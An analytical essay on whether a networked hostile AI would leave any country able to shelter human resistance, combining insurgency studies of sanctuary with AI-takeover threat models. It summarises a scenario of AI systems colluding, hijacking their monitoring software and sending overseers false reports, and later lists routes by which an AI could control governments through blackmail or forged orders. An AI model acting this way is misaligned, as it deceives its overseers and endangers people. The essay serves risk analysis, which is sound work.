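# Would a globally networked AI adversary leave any state able to shelter human resistance?

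## The Afghan sanctuary and the argument drawn from it

Afghan insurgents outlasted two stronger powers within about forty years. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 and left in 1989. American troops arrived in 2001, drove the Taliban from power, and left in 2021 as the Taliban retook Kabul. Historians give many reasons for the two withdrawals. In both wars, the insurgents could cross into Pakistan, where their enemy would not follow in force, and come back rested and resupplied.

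Some people in AI safety use past wars to judge how a conflict between humanity and a hostile AI system might go. Afghanistan looks encouraging because poorly armed fighters there wore down two superpowers. One reply is that the Afghans could shelter in a neighbouring country, an option humanity would lack. If copies of the AI system ran in every country's computer networks, it would already be present wherever the fighters fled. Hardly anyone has worked this reply out in print, so its premises have to come from research on insurgency and writing on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from the people who built them. These two literatures have little contact with each other.

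### Insurgents and their hosts

An insurgency is an armed campaign by a weaker, irregular force against a government or an occupying power. *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (Kott and Skarin, 2016) distinguishes it from other kinds of war by the role of civilians. By this account, a rebel army that fights openly as an identifiable military is not an insurgency, and neither is a terrorist movement that relies mainly on a tight network of professionals.

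Sanctuary is territory where insurgents can rest, train and resupply because their enemy cannot or will not attack them there. *Sanctuary and Survival*, a study of the Palestine Liberation Organisation in Lebanon, treats such a base area as central to insurgency and uses "sanctuary state" for a country that gives a group physical and political shelter. Mao Zedong, who fought from such bases in China, thought that guerrillas could not last long without a rear area. *How Insurgencies End*, a RAND comparison of 89 insurgencies, cites him on this point and adds that fighters with a secure space can hibernate if they must.

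Sanctuary is internal if it lies in the contested country, as the end point of the Chinese communists' Long March did, and external if it lies in another state, called the host state. Sanctuary is voluntary if the host permits it and involuntary if the host cannot prevent it. *How Insurgencies End* makes the same division and counts a host that tolerated insurgents but gave them nothing as voluntary. *External Support to Insurgencies* (Reider 2014) draws nearly the same line between active support, which is the deliberate provision of sanctuary, training, supplies, money or political backing, and passive support, which occurs when a neighbouring state cannot keep insurgents out. Insurgents with an unwilling host may have to stay in remote jungle or mountains without supply lines, whereas a willing host will often provide weapons as well as shelter.

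A host starts out as a third state, one that belongs to neither side of a conflict and decides for itself whom to help. Salehyan explains in *Transnational Rebels* that such states matter so much to insurgents because a government's strength stops at its borders, so rebels who would not survive its police and army at home organise abroad. Some neighbours are too weak to keep them out, while others, Salehyan notes in *Rebels Without Borders*, want to foster instability in a rival. Such a rival-minded neighbour is a patron, a power that arms or shelters a weaker group for its own purposes, and the group that depends on it is a client.

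### Pakistan in two wars

Soviet forces went into Afghanistan to prop up an increasingly isolated communist government. By then, hundreds of thousands of refugees were crossing the Durand Line, the long, porous border with Pakistan. The mujahideen, a loose collection of Islamist and tribal parties fighting the Soviets, crossed with them and after them, and their leaders set up offices in and around the Pakistani border city of Peshawar. Recruits went from the refugee camps to training and then into Afghanistan.

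Weapons took the same route. The United States provided some $2 billion in covert assistance in the Reagan years, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, distributed the arms. Mohammad Yousaf, who ran the ISI's Afghan bureau for much of the 1980s, wrote that the American role ended when a shipment reached Pakistan. From there, he wrote, the ISI "moved, allocated, and distributed every bullet", as quoted in The News International's *Soviet Afghanistan, and Kashmir*. Pakistan therefore provided much more than shelter. Its officers could favour one commander over another, which gave them considerable power over the commanders they supplied.

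Pakistan's rulers had their own reasons for backing the mujahideen. According to The News International's *Pakistan and the Soviet occupation*, General Zia-ul-Haq, the military ruler, asked the head of the ISI, General Akhtar Abdur Rahman, what the invasion meant for Pakistan. Akhtar predicted that the Soviets would sooner or later push through Baluchistan to a warm-water port and join India in destroying Pakistan, but that more aid to the mujahideen would bog Moscow down first. The CIA's *The Soviet Presence in Afghanistan* partly supports this fear, judging that Moscow would be better placed to intimidate Afghanistan's neighbours if it consolidated the occupation. The News International adds that Zia and Akhtar also meant to use the war to build up an insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir. These aims must have mattered a lot to them, because backing the mujahideen did Pakistan serious harm.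 Dawn lists a spread of Kalashnikovs, a trade in narcotics and an economy struggling with refugees.

Moscow's reasons for never occupying the Pakistani side of the border have to be partly inferred. An occupation would have meant a second war, against a country with American backing, while the first was going badly. E-International Relations' *Snake Oil* reproduces President Carter's January 1980 warning that the United States would use "any means necessary, including military force" against an outside attempt to control the Persian Gulf region. The warning did not mention Pakistan, so it is only indirect evidence of what Soviet planners feared, but it gave them reason to think that another advance in the area might bring in the United States. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, calls the conflict the bloodiest superpower proxy war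 of the 1980s, and the sponsors of a proxy war take care not to fight each other.

The second refuge was in the same area. When the American invasion of 2001 toppled the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled most of Afghanistan, its surviving leaders regrouped around Quetta in Baluchistan. The Haqqani network, an allied faction, based itself in North Waziristan, one of Pakistan's tribal areas. Recruits, money and bomb-making materials went into Afghanistan, and wounded or exhausted men came out. Whether Pakistan provided this sanctuary willingly is disputed. It was officially an American ally, and a large share of the supplies for the American force crossed its territory. But American officials accused the ISI of helping the Taliban, which Pakistan denied.

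The United States attacked this refuge but never occupied it. It flew drones over the tribal areas for years, and in 2011 it sent special forces to kill Osama bin Laden in the town of Abbottabad. *How Insurgencies End* considers remote strikes a poor way to deny sanctuary and cites those on Pakistan's tribal areas as its example. It also argues that any raid into Syria or Iran large enough to shut down the refuges of al-Qaeda in Iraq would have escalated the Iraq war and undermined American aims. It does not extend that argument to Pakistan, but the argument seems stronger there, because an occupation would have put American troops at war with a nuclear-armed country of some 200 million people, through which their own supplies came.

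Three things thus sustained the refuge in both wars. Pakistan's government, or a powerful part of it, had aims that the insurgents served, and its formal break with the Taliban in 2001, under American pressure, did not end the refuge. Attacking Pakistan risked a much larger war. And neither army managed to close the border, which ran through mountains and desert.

### An enemy without a border

The opponent in the AI version of the story is hypothetical. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. A networked adversary is a hostile AI whose copies run in, or can enter, computer networks in every country.

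In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman gives the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an unusually concrete account of how such a conflict might go. In his scenario, AI systems that would all like to take over collude against the people meant to direct them. They act at the same moment, so that none of them, including those assigned to police the others, gives the rest away. They break into the servers they run on and gain control of the software that people use to train and monitor them. From then on, people receive false, reassuring reports. Companies and governments go on building robots and automated weapons, partly because each great power fears that another will get there first. Eventually, a largely automated army refuses an order.

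Shulman also sketched a takeover that starts earlier, before the robots exist. In this version, the AI systems use methods that depend more on knowledge than on hardware, such as theft, hired helpers, engineered viruses and deals with human factions. They are more exposed at that stage because people could still destroy the servers.

In the 1980s, distrust between Moscow and Washington gave the Afghans a rich sponsor. In Shulman's account, distrust between great powers instead leads each of them to build the forces that the AI systems will later command, so their rivalry would arm the enemy of any human resistance.

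A state's ability to shelter human resistance depends largely on whether the adversary has only reach there or also control. Reach is the ability to read or disrupt a country's systems, and control is the ability to decide what its government and armed forces do. In a rough parallel from the Afghan wars, American drones could watch and strike North Waziristan, but Washington could not decide what the Pakistani army did there. An AI adversary might likewise have reach without control in many countries, at least for a time.

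Several rival AI systems might also exist, built by different companies or states and pursuing different goals, with none strong enough to subdue the others. They might compete for territory, hardware or human help. One might then, for its own reasons, shelter people fighting another, much as Zia did.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The Afghan insurgents lasted because they had a refuge in Pakistan. The evidence from other insurgencies is in "Why states shelter insurgents and why they stop".
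2. That refuge rested on a host with aims of its own, the danger of attacking the host, and a border that nobody could seal. The same section examines the host's aims, which are the support most likely to shift.
3. An AI system present in every country's networks could remove each support.
   - It could make the host's government expel the fighters, or take the decision out of that government's hands. "Whether reaching a country's networks means controlling its government" tests this.
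   - It could attack the host without fearing the consequences. Nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would cost the attacker more than it could gain, is the hardest obstacle here. "Whether nuclear weapons would protect a state that sheltered resistance" deals with it.
   - It could find people whom soldiers and aircraft missed. "Whether mountains and open borders would still hide people" takes up that claim.
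4. So no refuge would remain anywhere. "Which supports of sanctuary would survive" returns to this conclusion once the evidence is in.

All four steps assume a single adversary, or several that collude. "Several rival AI systems as patrons of human groups" drops that assumption.

Some serious scholars of insurgency dispute the opening premise. Reider, who himself thinks outside support is usually decisive, reports that Chalmers Johnson denied in 1962 that neighboring sanctuaries were the key to guerrilla war. Johnson pointed to China and Cuba, where guerrillas won without an unassailable refuge, and argued that a sanctuary's value depends on the loyalties of civilians inside the country. Anthony James Joes disagreed, holding that a guerrilla army with secure supplies and a recovery area is virtually impossible to defeat, though he too specified that the army must be popular. If Johnson is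 right, losing all foreign sanctuaries would hurt human resistance less than the argument supposes, and the loyalties of the people living under the AI system would matter more.

A second difficulty is how the supports combine. If a refuge needs all of them, the adversary has to remove only one, perhaps by blackmailing a single cabinet, but if any one is enough, it has to remove them all. The Afghan record suggests something in between. Mountains can partly substitute for a host's consent, since fighters may live, though less well, in country that an unwilling government does not control. The danger of escalation cannot substitute for consent, because it keeps out a foreign army but does not protect insurgents whose own host wants to arrest them. An AI system that controlled the host's government would therefore have no need to risk a war with it, and the insurgents would have only the terrain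 to protect them.

The conclusion also requires that the adversary would act, but the third step concerns only whether it could. An AI system that could clear every valley on Earth might see no point in doing so.

### Third states and territory not yet conquered

If the AI system is at war with all humans, no human state is a third state, because every one of them is already a party to the war. A country that still holds out may be well armed and well hidden, and it may take in fighters from elsewhere, but it is still the next target. Pakistan was protected partly because Moscow and Washington each had something to lose by making an enemy of it. A state that is an enemy from the start has no such protection, and has to rely on being too dangerous, too remote or too unimportant to attack.

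*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page on the site AISafety.info, discusses people in this position. Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk had pointed to the large populations in remote and harsh places that might survive an AI system's nuclear or biological strike. The system might leave them alone because they posed no threat, so long as they did not start to rebuild civilisation. According to the page, however, the system's industry would keep growing and eventually make the planet unliveable for them. The condition that they pose no threat creates a problem sooner. Insurgents use a sanctuary as a base for fighting, whereas people spared because they are harmless would lose their refuge if they resisted.

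If the AI system is at war with only some humans, there would be third states, and some might even be on good terms with it. Shulman told Patel that an AI system could bargain with human factions and offer technology and other advantages to countries that collaborated. A country that accepted these would have a strong reason to hand over fugitives. It would also have a choice, as Pakistan did, so it could change its mind or play both sides.

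Which of the two wars is likelier depends on why the system fights. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives several reasons a system might kill people on a mass scale, including that deaths help it hold on to power, that its industrial expansion destroys what people need to live, and that it actively wants people dead. A system that kills to keep power has reason to spare whoever helps it, so third states could last. Unchecked industrial expansion would kill the system's allies along with its enemies. The kind of war could also change. A system that was weak at first might court most governments, fight a few, and turn on the rest years later, ending any refuge they had offered.

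### Afghanistan in the debate about AI takeover

Afghanistan comes up only occasionally in this debate, and Pakistan hardly at all. The most instructive exchange took place in the comments under a post by Kokotajlo (2019), *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A soft takeoff is a gradual rise in AI capability rather than a sudden leap. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Many people thought that only a sudden leap could produce one. Kokotajlo argued against this view by analogy with history, but later added a note that the argument contained a big mistake.

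The discussion centered on a thought experiment in which the Germany of 1939 goes back to 1910 and tries to conquer Europe with weapons thirty years more advanced. One commenter thought it would fail because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied its tanks with fuel and steel. The commenter then cited the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real war with a technology gap of about that size. Most serious weapons in the country in 2001 were left over from the war against the Soviets, yet the invasion still ended as a political defeat. Another participant, who defended the German scenario, accepted the Afghan example but was unsure what it taught about AI. The first commenter was also unsure, and took it only as a warning that capability and goals cannot be separated in the way people usually assume.

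That warning weakens the first premise, but it also suggests worse prospects for human resistance. American forces could beat any Taliban unit they caught in the open, but Washington wanted an Afghan government that would survive after they left, and firepower did little to create one. On this reading, the Taliban lasted because of what their enemy was trying to achieve, and Pakistan helped but was not the cause. Instead of a friendly government, an AI system may want land, electricity and no interference, and it could secure those with much cruder force.

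An AI adversary might also have no home to go back to. *How Insurgencies End* quotes Thomas Hammes on the Iraqi insurgents of about 2004, whose greatest strength, he thought, was that they did not have to win, only to keep fighting until the coalition gave up and left. This strategy works against an enemy that can leave. Feffer makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* about the Taliban, who "outwaited the occupying army". But his column is about AI in the American and Israeli war on Iran, in which people direct the machines and can tire of the war, so the lesson applies to an AI adversary only if that adversary can also tire.

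The commenter under Kokotajlo's post also suggested that several advanced AI systems might each have a chance to seize power at different times and let it pass out of uncertainty. The commenter added that two might hold a decisive advantage at once, as the United States and the Soviet Union both held arsenals that could end civilisation. Strictly, two actors cannot both be able to impose their will on everyone, but they can both be able to destroy each other, as was the case when Pakistan found a sponsor.

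Writers who expect an AI takeover to succeed mostly cite other wars. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for the risks of superintelligent AI, illustrates takeover with Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, the Normans in England, the Manchus in China and the European division of Africa, among others. The list includes no occupation worn down by guerrillas, so it cannot show how often the stronger side wins. Two of its examples do show how outsiders can matter. Cortés, with a small force, won over peoples who resented Aztec rule, and groups that might have sheltered his enemies marched with him. Napoleon eventually lost his conquests to what the essay describes as an enormous external coalition, made up of states he had not managed to control.

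## Why states shelter insurgents and why they stop

### What 89 insurgencies show about outside help

*How Insurgencies End*, a 2010 study by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, examined 89 insurgencies. For each one, a researcher judged the outcome and recorded details such as whether the insurgents had a refuge, whether the host gave it willingly, and whether any state backed them. The government won 28 of these wars and lost 26. Another 19 had mixed outcomes, in which the government typically survived but made concessions, and 16 were still going on or had no clear end.

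The table sorts the wars by type of refuge and then by type of outside support. The counts for support that lasted are the published total minus the cases where support ended.

| | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sanctuary | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Involuntary sanctuary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| State support that lasted | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
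| State support that ended | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Support from non-state groups only | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| No outside support | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 |

Insurgents with state support won 21 decided cases and lost 11. Of these, the groups whose sponsor wholly withdrew its support won 2 and lost 8, while the rest won 19 and lost 3.

Chance can hardly explain so wide a gap, but the withdrawals may not have caused the defeats. Sponsors tend to drop groups that look likely to lose. A group that wins within a few years also counts as having kept its sponsor, even if that sponsor might have abandoned it in a longer war. Connable and Libicki warn that their findings are correlations, and that outside support may not have caused the victories it accompanied. They also concede that their researchers' judgements were partly subjective.

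The figures on sanctuary are weaker. In its summary of the study, RAND concludes that a refuge improves insurgents' chances only if the host provides it voluntarily. Insurgents with a willing host won about 62 percent of their decided cases, compared with 50 percent for those with an unwilling host. But Connable and Libicki suggest, as a rule of thumb, not ruling out chance unless outcomes differ by roughly 20 percent. Insurgents with no refuge won 19 percent, far less than either group. Most of the groups with unwilling hosts also had little or no outside support, so they may have done worse because they lacked weapons and money.

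RAND adds that a refuge inside the country may be as valuable to insurgents as a willing host abroad. The study doesn't count internal refuges separately, and its fullest example is Anbar, a province of western Iraq. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and other insurgents held the city of Fallujah for much of 2004, and afterwards used desert and farmland elsewhere in Anbar. Foreign fighters and supplies came in through Syria. In 2007, American reinforcements and tribal militias forced the group out of its refuges, and within a year it had lost the province. Connable and Libicki doubt that losing Syria would have done nearly as much damage. The Anbar insurgents could do without a host because weapons from Saddam Hussein's old bunkers were plentiful in Iraq, and many of the fighters were former soldiers who needed little training.

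Later studies mostly confirm that outside help matters, but they make the correlations harder to interpret. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Idean Salehyan, Kristian Gleditsch and David Cunningham, 2011) found that states favour rebels of middling strength, because help to very weak groups is likely to be wasted and very strong groups have less need of it. Sponsors therefore choose groups that already have some chance of success, which would make their help look more effective than it is.

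Luis Martínez (2017), in *Transnational Insurgents*, found a way around this problem by studying the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement. Hugo Chávez, who was sympathetic to the FARC, became president of neighbouring Venezuela in 1999. Martínez compared Colombian districts on the Venezuelan border with other districts before and after that date, and found that FARC activity rose more along the border. Because the FARC did not choose Venezuela's president, this is better evidence that a friendly host causes more fighting. The FARC never won, and the study does not show that a friendly host brings victory.

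David Carter (2012), in *A Blessing or a Curse?*, studied terrorist groups, whose position is similar but not identical to that of insurgents. Money and other resources from a state helped these groups survive, but a safe haven in the sponsor's territory raised the risk that their target would destroy them. Carter argues that a host who fears reprisals has reason to pass on information about the groups it shelters, so a government can betray insurgents while it continues to house them.

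### A model of the host's choice

States sponsor insurgents for many reasons, most of which fit into one comparison. The rule below is this report's simplification, not a finding from the literature.

Shelter the insurgents if B > (p × C) + R

Here B is the benefit the host's rulers get from the insurgents, including any trouble they avoid by not fighting them. The chance that the insurgents' enemy detects the arrangement is p, and C is the harm the resulting punishment would do. R is the reward the enemy offers for expelling the insurgents.

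Suppose that the Taliban were worth 10 to Pakistan's generals after 2001, as a force that could stop a government friendly to India from settling in Kabul. Suppose also that the harm to Pakistan from punishment would have been 20, the chance of detection was 0.3, and the reward was 2. The right-hand side is then 0.3 × 20 + 2 = 8, which is less than 10, so Pakistan shelters the Taliban and would continue to until the chance of detection passed 0.4.

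Secrecy was probably not decisive, despite these numbers. In September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the Haqqani network was "a veritable arm" of the ISI. By then p was close to 1. But Washington needed Pakistan's cooperation and worried about the stability of a nuclear-armed state, so it was willing to punish Pakistan only lightly. If p is 1 and C is 6, the right-hand side is again 8. An AI adversary that could read every government's messages would bring p close to 1 everywhere, but this would matter only if it could also punish heavily.

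The reward for expelling the Taliban was smaller than it looked. President Trump complained in January 2018 that the United States had given Pakistan more than $33 billion in fifteen years. Pakistan received most of this money even though the Taliban were still there, so it hardly counts towards R, which covers only what the host would gain by expelling them.

Pakistan's rulers did respond to rewards when they valued the militants less. Pervez Musharraf, who ruled the country after 2001, wrote in his memoir *In the Line of Fire* that Pakistan had handed 369 al-Qaeda suspects to the United States and earned millions of dollars in bounties. If those men were worth 1 to the generals, less than the same right-hand side of 8, the generals would hand them over.

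The model treats its four quantities as independent, but in practice they affect one another. For example, punishing a state can raise the benefit of sheltering insurgents. After a republican coup in North Yemen in 1962, Egypt sent troops to defend the new government against royalist insurgents. Saudi Arabia stayed out of the war for the first six months, but began to fund the royalists after Egyptian aircraft attacked Saudi villages across the border. According to *How Insurgencies End*, this help was enough to bring the war to a standstill.

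Insurgents can also harm the state that shelters them. In the 1960s the Angolan insurgent movement UNITA cut a railway that carried the trade of Zambia, one of its main sponsors, and Zambia withdrew its support for a time. The model has no separate term for such damage, so it has to be counted as a reduction in B.

### Three hosts that changed their minds

The Greek communists who took up arms after the Second World War depended on Yugoslavia for weapons, training and a place to recover. When the Greek army drove them out of their mountain bases in 1948, they crossed the border, reorganised and came back. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, had by then quarrelled with Stalin, and the Greek party sided with Moscow. Tito closed the border in July 1949. Albania kept helping but could not replace the lost supplies, and the war was over by the end of the year.

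Two terms of the model had changed at once. A Greek party loyal to Stalin was worth much less to Tito and might even have become a threat. The Soviet bloc had also cut off Yugoslavia's trade, so he needed credit from the Western countries backing the Greek government. These are reasonable inferences about his motives. Tito's decision was only one cause of the communists' defeat. They had also begun to hold ground and fight as regular light infantry, with about 20,000 troops against an army of nearly 200,000. That army had a better commander by 1949 and was already winning when the border closed.

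The Iraqi Kurds lost their refuge faster, and in exchange for a clearer concession. In the early 1970s the Shah of Iran armed and sheltered the forces of Mustafa Barzani, who wanted autonomy from Baghdad, and the CIA gave covert help. The congressional inquiry under Otis Pike concluded in 1976 that the Shah and the American leadership had wanted the fighting to continue and weaken Iraq, but had not wanted the Kurds to win. In March 1975, at Algiers, Saddam Hussein offered the Shah the border Iran had long demanded, down the middle of the Shatt al-Arab, the river between the two countries. Iran stopped its support at once and the revolt collapsed within weeks. More than 100,000 Kurds fled to Iran, which let them in but no longer let them fight from its territory.

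In the model's terms, B had hardly changed, but R had become very large because the Kurds had fought so well. The more damage a client does, the more its enemy will offer the patron to close the border. A patron who wants the insurgents to win may refuse such an offer, but the Shah wanted a concession from Iraq and got it.

Saddam renounced the agreement in 1980 and invaded Iran, and Iran's new revolutionary government again supported Iraqi Kurdish fighters. A state that expels insurgents in return for a reward keeps its border closed only as long as it expects the other side to honour the deal.

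Pakistan broke with the Taliban after the insurgents had won. It saw the Taliban government that took power in 2021 as a potential ally, according to Shahzad (2026), in *What has turned the Afghan Taliban and Pakistan from partners to foes?* It had expected leverage over the new rulers, but they would not put Pakistan's security priorities above their own, according to a report summarised in IANS's *Pakistan in active conflict with Afghan regime it once considered strategic asset* (2026). Pakistan could arrest Taliban leaders or cut off their supplies while they were in exile, but it had much less to threaten them with once they governed Afghanistan.

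The roles have also reversed, and Pakistan is now the stronger neighbour trying to close an alleged refuge. It accuses the Afghan Taliban of letting Tehreek-e-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), an insurgent movement that fights the Pakistani state, operate from Afghan territory. The Afghan Taliban deny this. Singh (2026) puts the accusation at the centre of a dispute that also covers the border, trade and the return of Afghan refugees.

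Pakistan has mostly used punishment to try to stop Afghanistan from sheltering insurgents. Its air strikes on alleged TTP hideouts in June 2026 opened the third major armed confrontation between the two countries since October 2025, even though China was trying to mediate, according to The Pioneer's *Pakistan confirms Air Strikes on alleged TTP hideouts in Afghanistan* (2026). About three quiet months followed. On September 24, the Pakistani air force hit ten locations in its second round of strikes in four days.

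Pakistan carried out another round of airstrikes in Afghanistan on October 1. The Taliban said the strikes killed nine people, including women and children, while Pakistan said they killed 22 "terrorists" (Reuters, *Pakistani airstrikes kill nine in Afghanistan, Taliban say*, 2026). By that month the border had been shut for a year. Khattak's *Families Torn Apart, Trade At A Standstill* describes tens of thousands of people without work on both sides, so the closure hurts Pakistanis as well.

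In October, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, tried a different approach, warning that the militants might come to threaten Taliban rule itself (AP, *Pakistan urges Afghan Taliban to stop militants from carrying out cross-border attacks*, 2026). In the model's terms, he was arguing that B was lower than the Taliban thought. The Taliban may instead fear that TTP fighters would turn on them if they tried to disarm the group.

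By late November the pressure had only partly worked. *Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure* (Yousaf, 2026) reports that Pakistani officials confirmed the Taliban had detained some TTP militants, but one source could not say whether the detentions were permanent or "just an eyewash". The Taliban's supreme leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, had also reportedly ordered officials to bring back fighters who left their areas without his permission. The Pakistani officials denied that the two governments were talking in Doha and said Pakistan would keep up its policy until Kabul took clear and verifiable action.

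Kenneth Schultz's *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (2010) explains that verification is difficult because a host can promise to stop supporting rebels and then continue in secret. Its enemy therefore has little reason to reward the promise. The model leaves out this problem by assuming that the enemy knows when the host has expelled the rebels and rewards it for doing so.

The Taliban government accuses Pakistan of sheltering its opponents. IANS's *Afghanistan-Pakistan rift deepens over Kabul's allegations of Islamabad backing anti-Taliban groups* (2026) reports a Taliban spokesman's claim that men who attacked targets in Badakhshan, in north-eastern Afghanistan, came from the Pakistani region of Chitral and fled back there. The spokesman also said that Pakistani soldiers had accompanied them. Pakistan rejects the accusation. Afrasiab Khattak, a former Pakistani senator, claims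 that anti-Taliban leaders hold meetings in Pakistan, while the academic Kandeel Abbas regards military support as more serious than political backing. If the Taliban's account is true, Pakistan is again backing Afghan insurgents, this time against the Taliban, which it once supported.

More than a year of bombing and lost trade had persuaded the Taliban to do very little that Pakistan could confirm. The simplest explanation within the model is that the Taliban value the TTP highly or would suffer heavily in a fight with it. The Taliban may also be unable to control all of the TTP's fighters, in which case the refuge is partly involuntary and punishing the Taliban will not close it.

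### Cuba's refuge at home

Fidel Castro's rebels won from the mountains of eastern Cuba, without a friendly neighbour across a land border. In the summer of 1958 Fulgencio Batista's government sent an army of 30,000 to 40,000 men to find perhaps 300 full-time fighters. The rebels won several well-publicised engagements and kept their force intact. Soldiers then deserted in large numbers, other insurgent groups put themselves under Castro's command, and by January 1, 1959, Batista had gone.

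Castro's victory in Cuba is the strongest evidence for the view that insurgents can do without a host state. It fits the finding in *How Insurgencies End* that weak insurgencies won half of their decided cases, particularly against weak or inept governments. But Castro's rebels relied on the outside world more than the legend suggests. They had trained in Mexico before they landed in 1956. Batista's government also depended on the United States, which withdrew its political and military support in March 1958, a few months before his offensive.

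Other revolutionaries found Castro's victory hard to repeat. Che Guevara, who fought beside him, concluded that a small mobile band could start a revolution almost anywhere and should not tie itself to fixed bases. He died in Bolivia in 1967 trying to start one that way. Connable and Libicki cite an estimate that every Latin American insurrection that followed the Cuban model failed. They also quote Thomas Hammes's view that Castro's success depended on conditions peculiar to Cuba, including a regime already close to collapse.

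The mountains gave Castro time, and Batista's army fell apart while he held out there. An internal refuge is therefore most useful against an enemy whose soldiers may stop obeying, and an army of machines would have no conscripts to become discouraged.

### Worlds with no outside

In every case so far there was somewhere else to go, or at least another government with a stake in the result. Edward Gibbon described a world without such a refuge in the first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776). In the Europe of his day, a man who angered a tyrant could easily escape across a nearby border to safety, a new career and perhaps the means of revenge. Under the emperors, Gibbon wrote, the whole world was "a safe and dreary prison" for their enemies. The ocean, deserts and hostile tribes lay beyond the frontier, along with dependent kings who would gladly hand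 over a fugitive to win the emperor's protection.

Those dependent kings fit the model exactly. They had almost nothing to gain from sheltering a fugitive and Rome could ruin them, so both punishment and reward favored refusing refuge. Their kingdoms were separate states with their own borders and rulers, yet they offered no refuge. Third states can therefore stop serving as refuges without being conquered, if one power is strong enough to frighten or reward all the others.

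Gibbon exaggerated, though. The Parthian empire to the east was a real rival to Rome. Suetonius, a Roman biographer, recalled that around AD 88 the Parthians strongly supported a man who pretended to be the dead emperor Nero, and surrendered him only with great reluctance. Rome also had trouble catching fugitives within its own territory. The historian Cassius Dio described a bandit called Bulla who, with some 600 men, robbed travellers in Italy for two years in the early third century while soldiers hunted him. They caught him only after a woman he was involved with betrayed him. Emperors also had good reason to fear their own generals. Vespasian took the throne in AD 69 with legions from the eastern provinces and without a foreign host.

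Gibbon was writing about a lone nobleman who had displeased the emperor. The description may be nearly right for such a man, but it fits an organised band less well and a rebellious army hardly at all.

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what might allow a totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of its subjects' lives, to last for a very long time. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had to keep up militarily with freer and richer countries, and their subjects and officials could see that life was better there. A world government would have no outside rivals, so it could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and nobody could compare it with a better alternative. Caplan's personal estimate, which he did not calculate, was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government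 will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

For Caplan, other countries matter mainly as competitors and examples, while insurgents need them for weapons and shelter. A world with no outside countries would lose all of these at once, so Caplan's argument and Gibbon's reinforce each other.

One objection is that outsiders have a mixed record of weakening such regimes. North Korea has lasted since 1948 beside a South that became far richer and takes in its refugees. Most people who escape cross into China first, and China sends many of them back, so even a regime with powerful neighbours can be nearly as hard to leave as the Roman Empire Gibbon described.

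A stronger objection starts from Caplan's own account, which gives succession great weight. Totalitarian rule softened in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death and in China after Mao's because their successors had different aims. A world government would have succession crises too, whether or not any states remained outside it. Caplan accepted this and worried that life-extension technology might prevent these crises by keeping one ruler in place. An AI system that did not age would have the same advantage, as long as its goals stayed stable.

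A world government might also break up, and each part would then be outside the others' control. Rome came close to this in the third century. Gaul broke away under its own emperors in 260, and Palmyra, a city in the Syrian desert, later took control of much of the east. For some years, people in the Roman world again had several governments to choose between. The emperor Aurelian had reconquered both regions by 274.

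## Whether reaching a country's networks means controlling its government

Rome's dependent kings gave up fugitives because the emperor could ruin them, but the decision was still theirs. An AI system with access to every country's computers might have similar power over modern governments, or much more. The argument from Afghanistan requires the AI either to control every government that could shelter a resistance or to have so much power over them that none would ever refuse its demands.

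### Four levels from reach to control

An AI system at war with human fighters could read the communications of a country that might shelter them, disrupt its services, pressure its leaders with money or threats, or make the leaders' decisions for them. Reading and disruption are forms of reach, while making the decisions is control. Pressure falls between the two, because leaders under pressure still choose, though from worse options.

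The table applies the earlier rule that rulers shelter insurgents when B > (p × C) + R, where B is the benefit to the rulers, p is the chance of detection, C is the harm from punishment and R is the reward for expulsion.

| What the AI system does | Effect on the host's choice | What the government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reads communications | Raises p | Shelter the fighters openly, or use couriers |
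| Disrupts services | Raises C | Disconnect, repair the damage or endure it |
| Pays or threatens leaders | Raises R or C | Refuse, bargain or pretend to comply |
| Runs decisions | Removes the choice | Nothing, until people regain command |

An adversary that reads a government's messages learns its secrets, but the government can still make its own decisions. Pakistan, for example, kept sheltering the Taliban after Washington found out. Reading the messages does make it easier to pressure the government, since an adversary that knows which minister has debts or a hidden illness knows whom to approach.

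Disrupting a host country's networks could backfire on the adversary. A government can shelter fighters simply by leaving them alone, but expelling them takes police, informers, prisons and working communications. An AI system that shut down the host's networks as punishment would damage the services the government needs in order to comply. If the damage went far enough, the government could not expel the fighters even if it wanted to, and threatening it would not close the sanctuary.

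Bribes and blackmail work on individuals. A blackmailed president loses most of his freedom, but the state can still act independently as long as his colleagues can find out and replace him. An adversary could try to blackmail the cabinet, the generals and the opposition at once, but any one of the targets might go public.

The system could gain control by forging orders, so that soldiers obeyed a message the president never sent, or by operating the weapons itself, as in Shulman's scenario. Officials could also come to rely on its advice so heavily that they approved whatever it recommended. The system would then be making the government's decisions, perhaps without anyone in the government noticing.

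### Who is connected

The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet and that 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93 percent of people are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. But 97 percent of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G network, so roughly seven in eight of those who are offline must already have a signal where they live.

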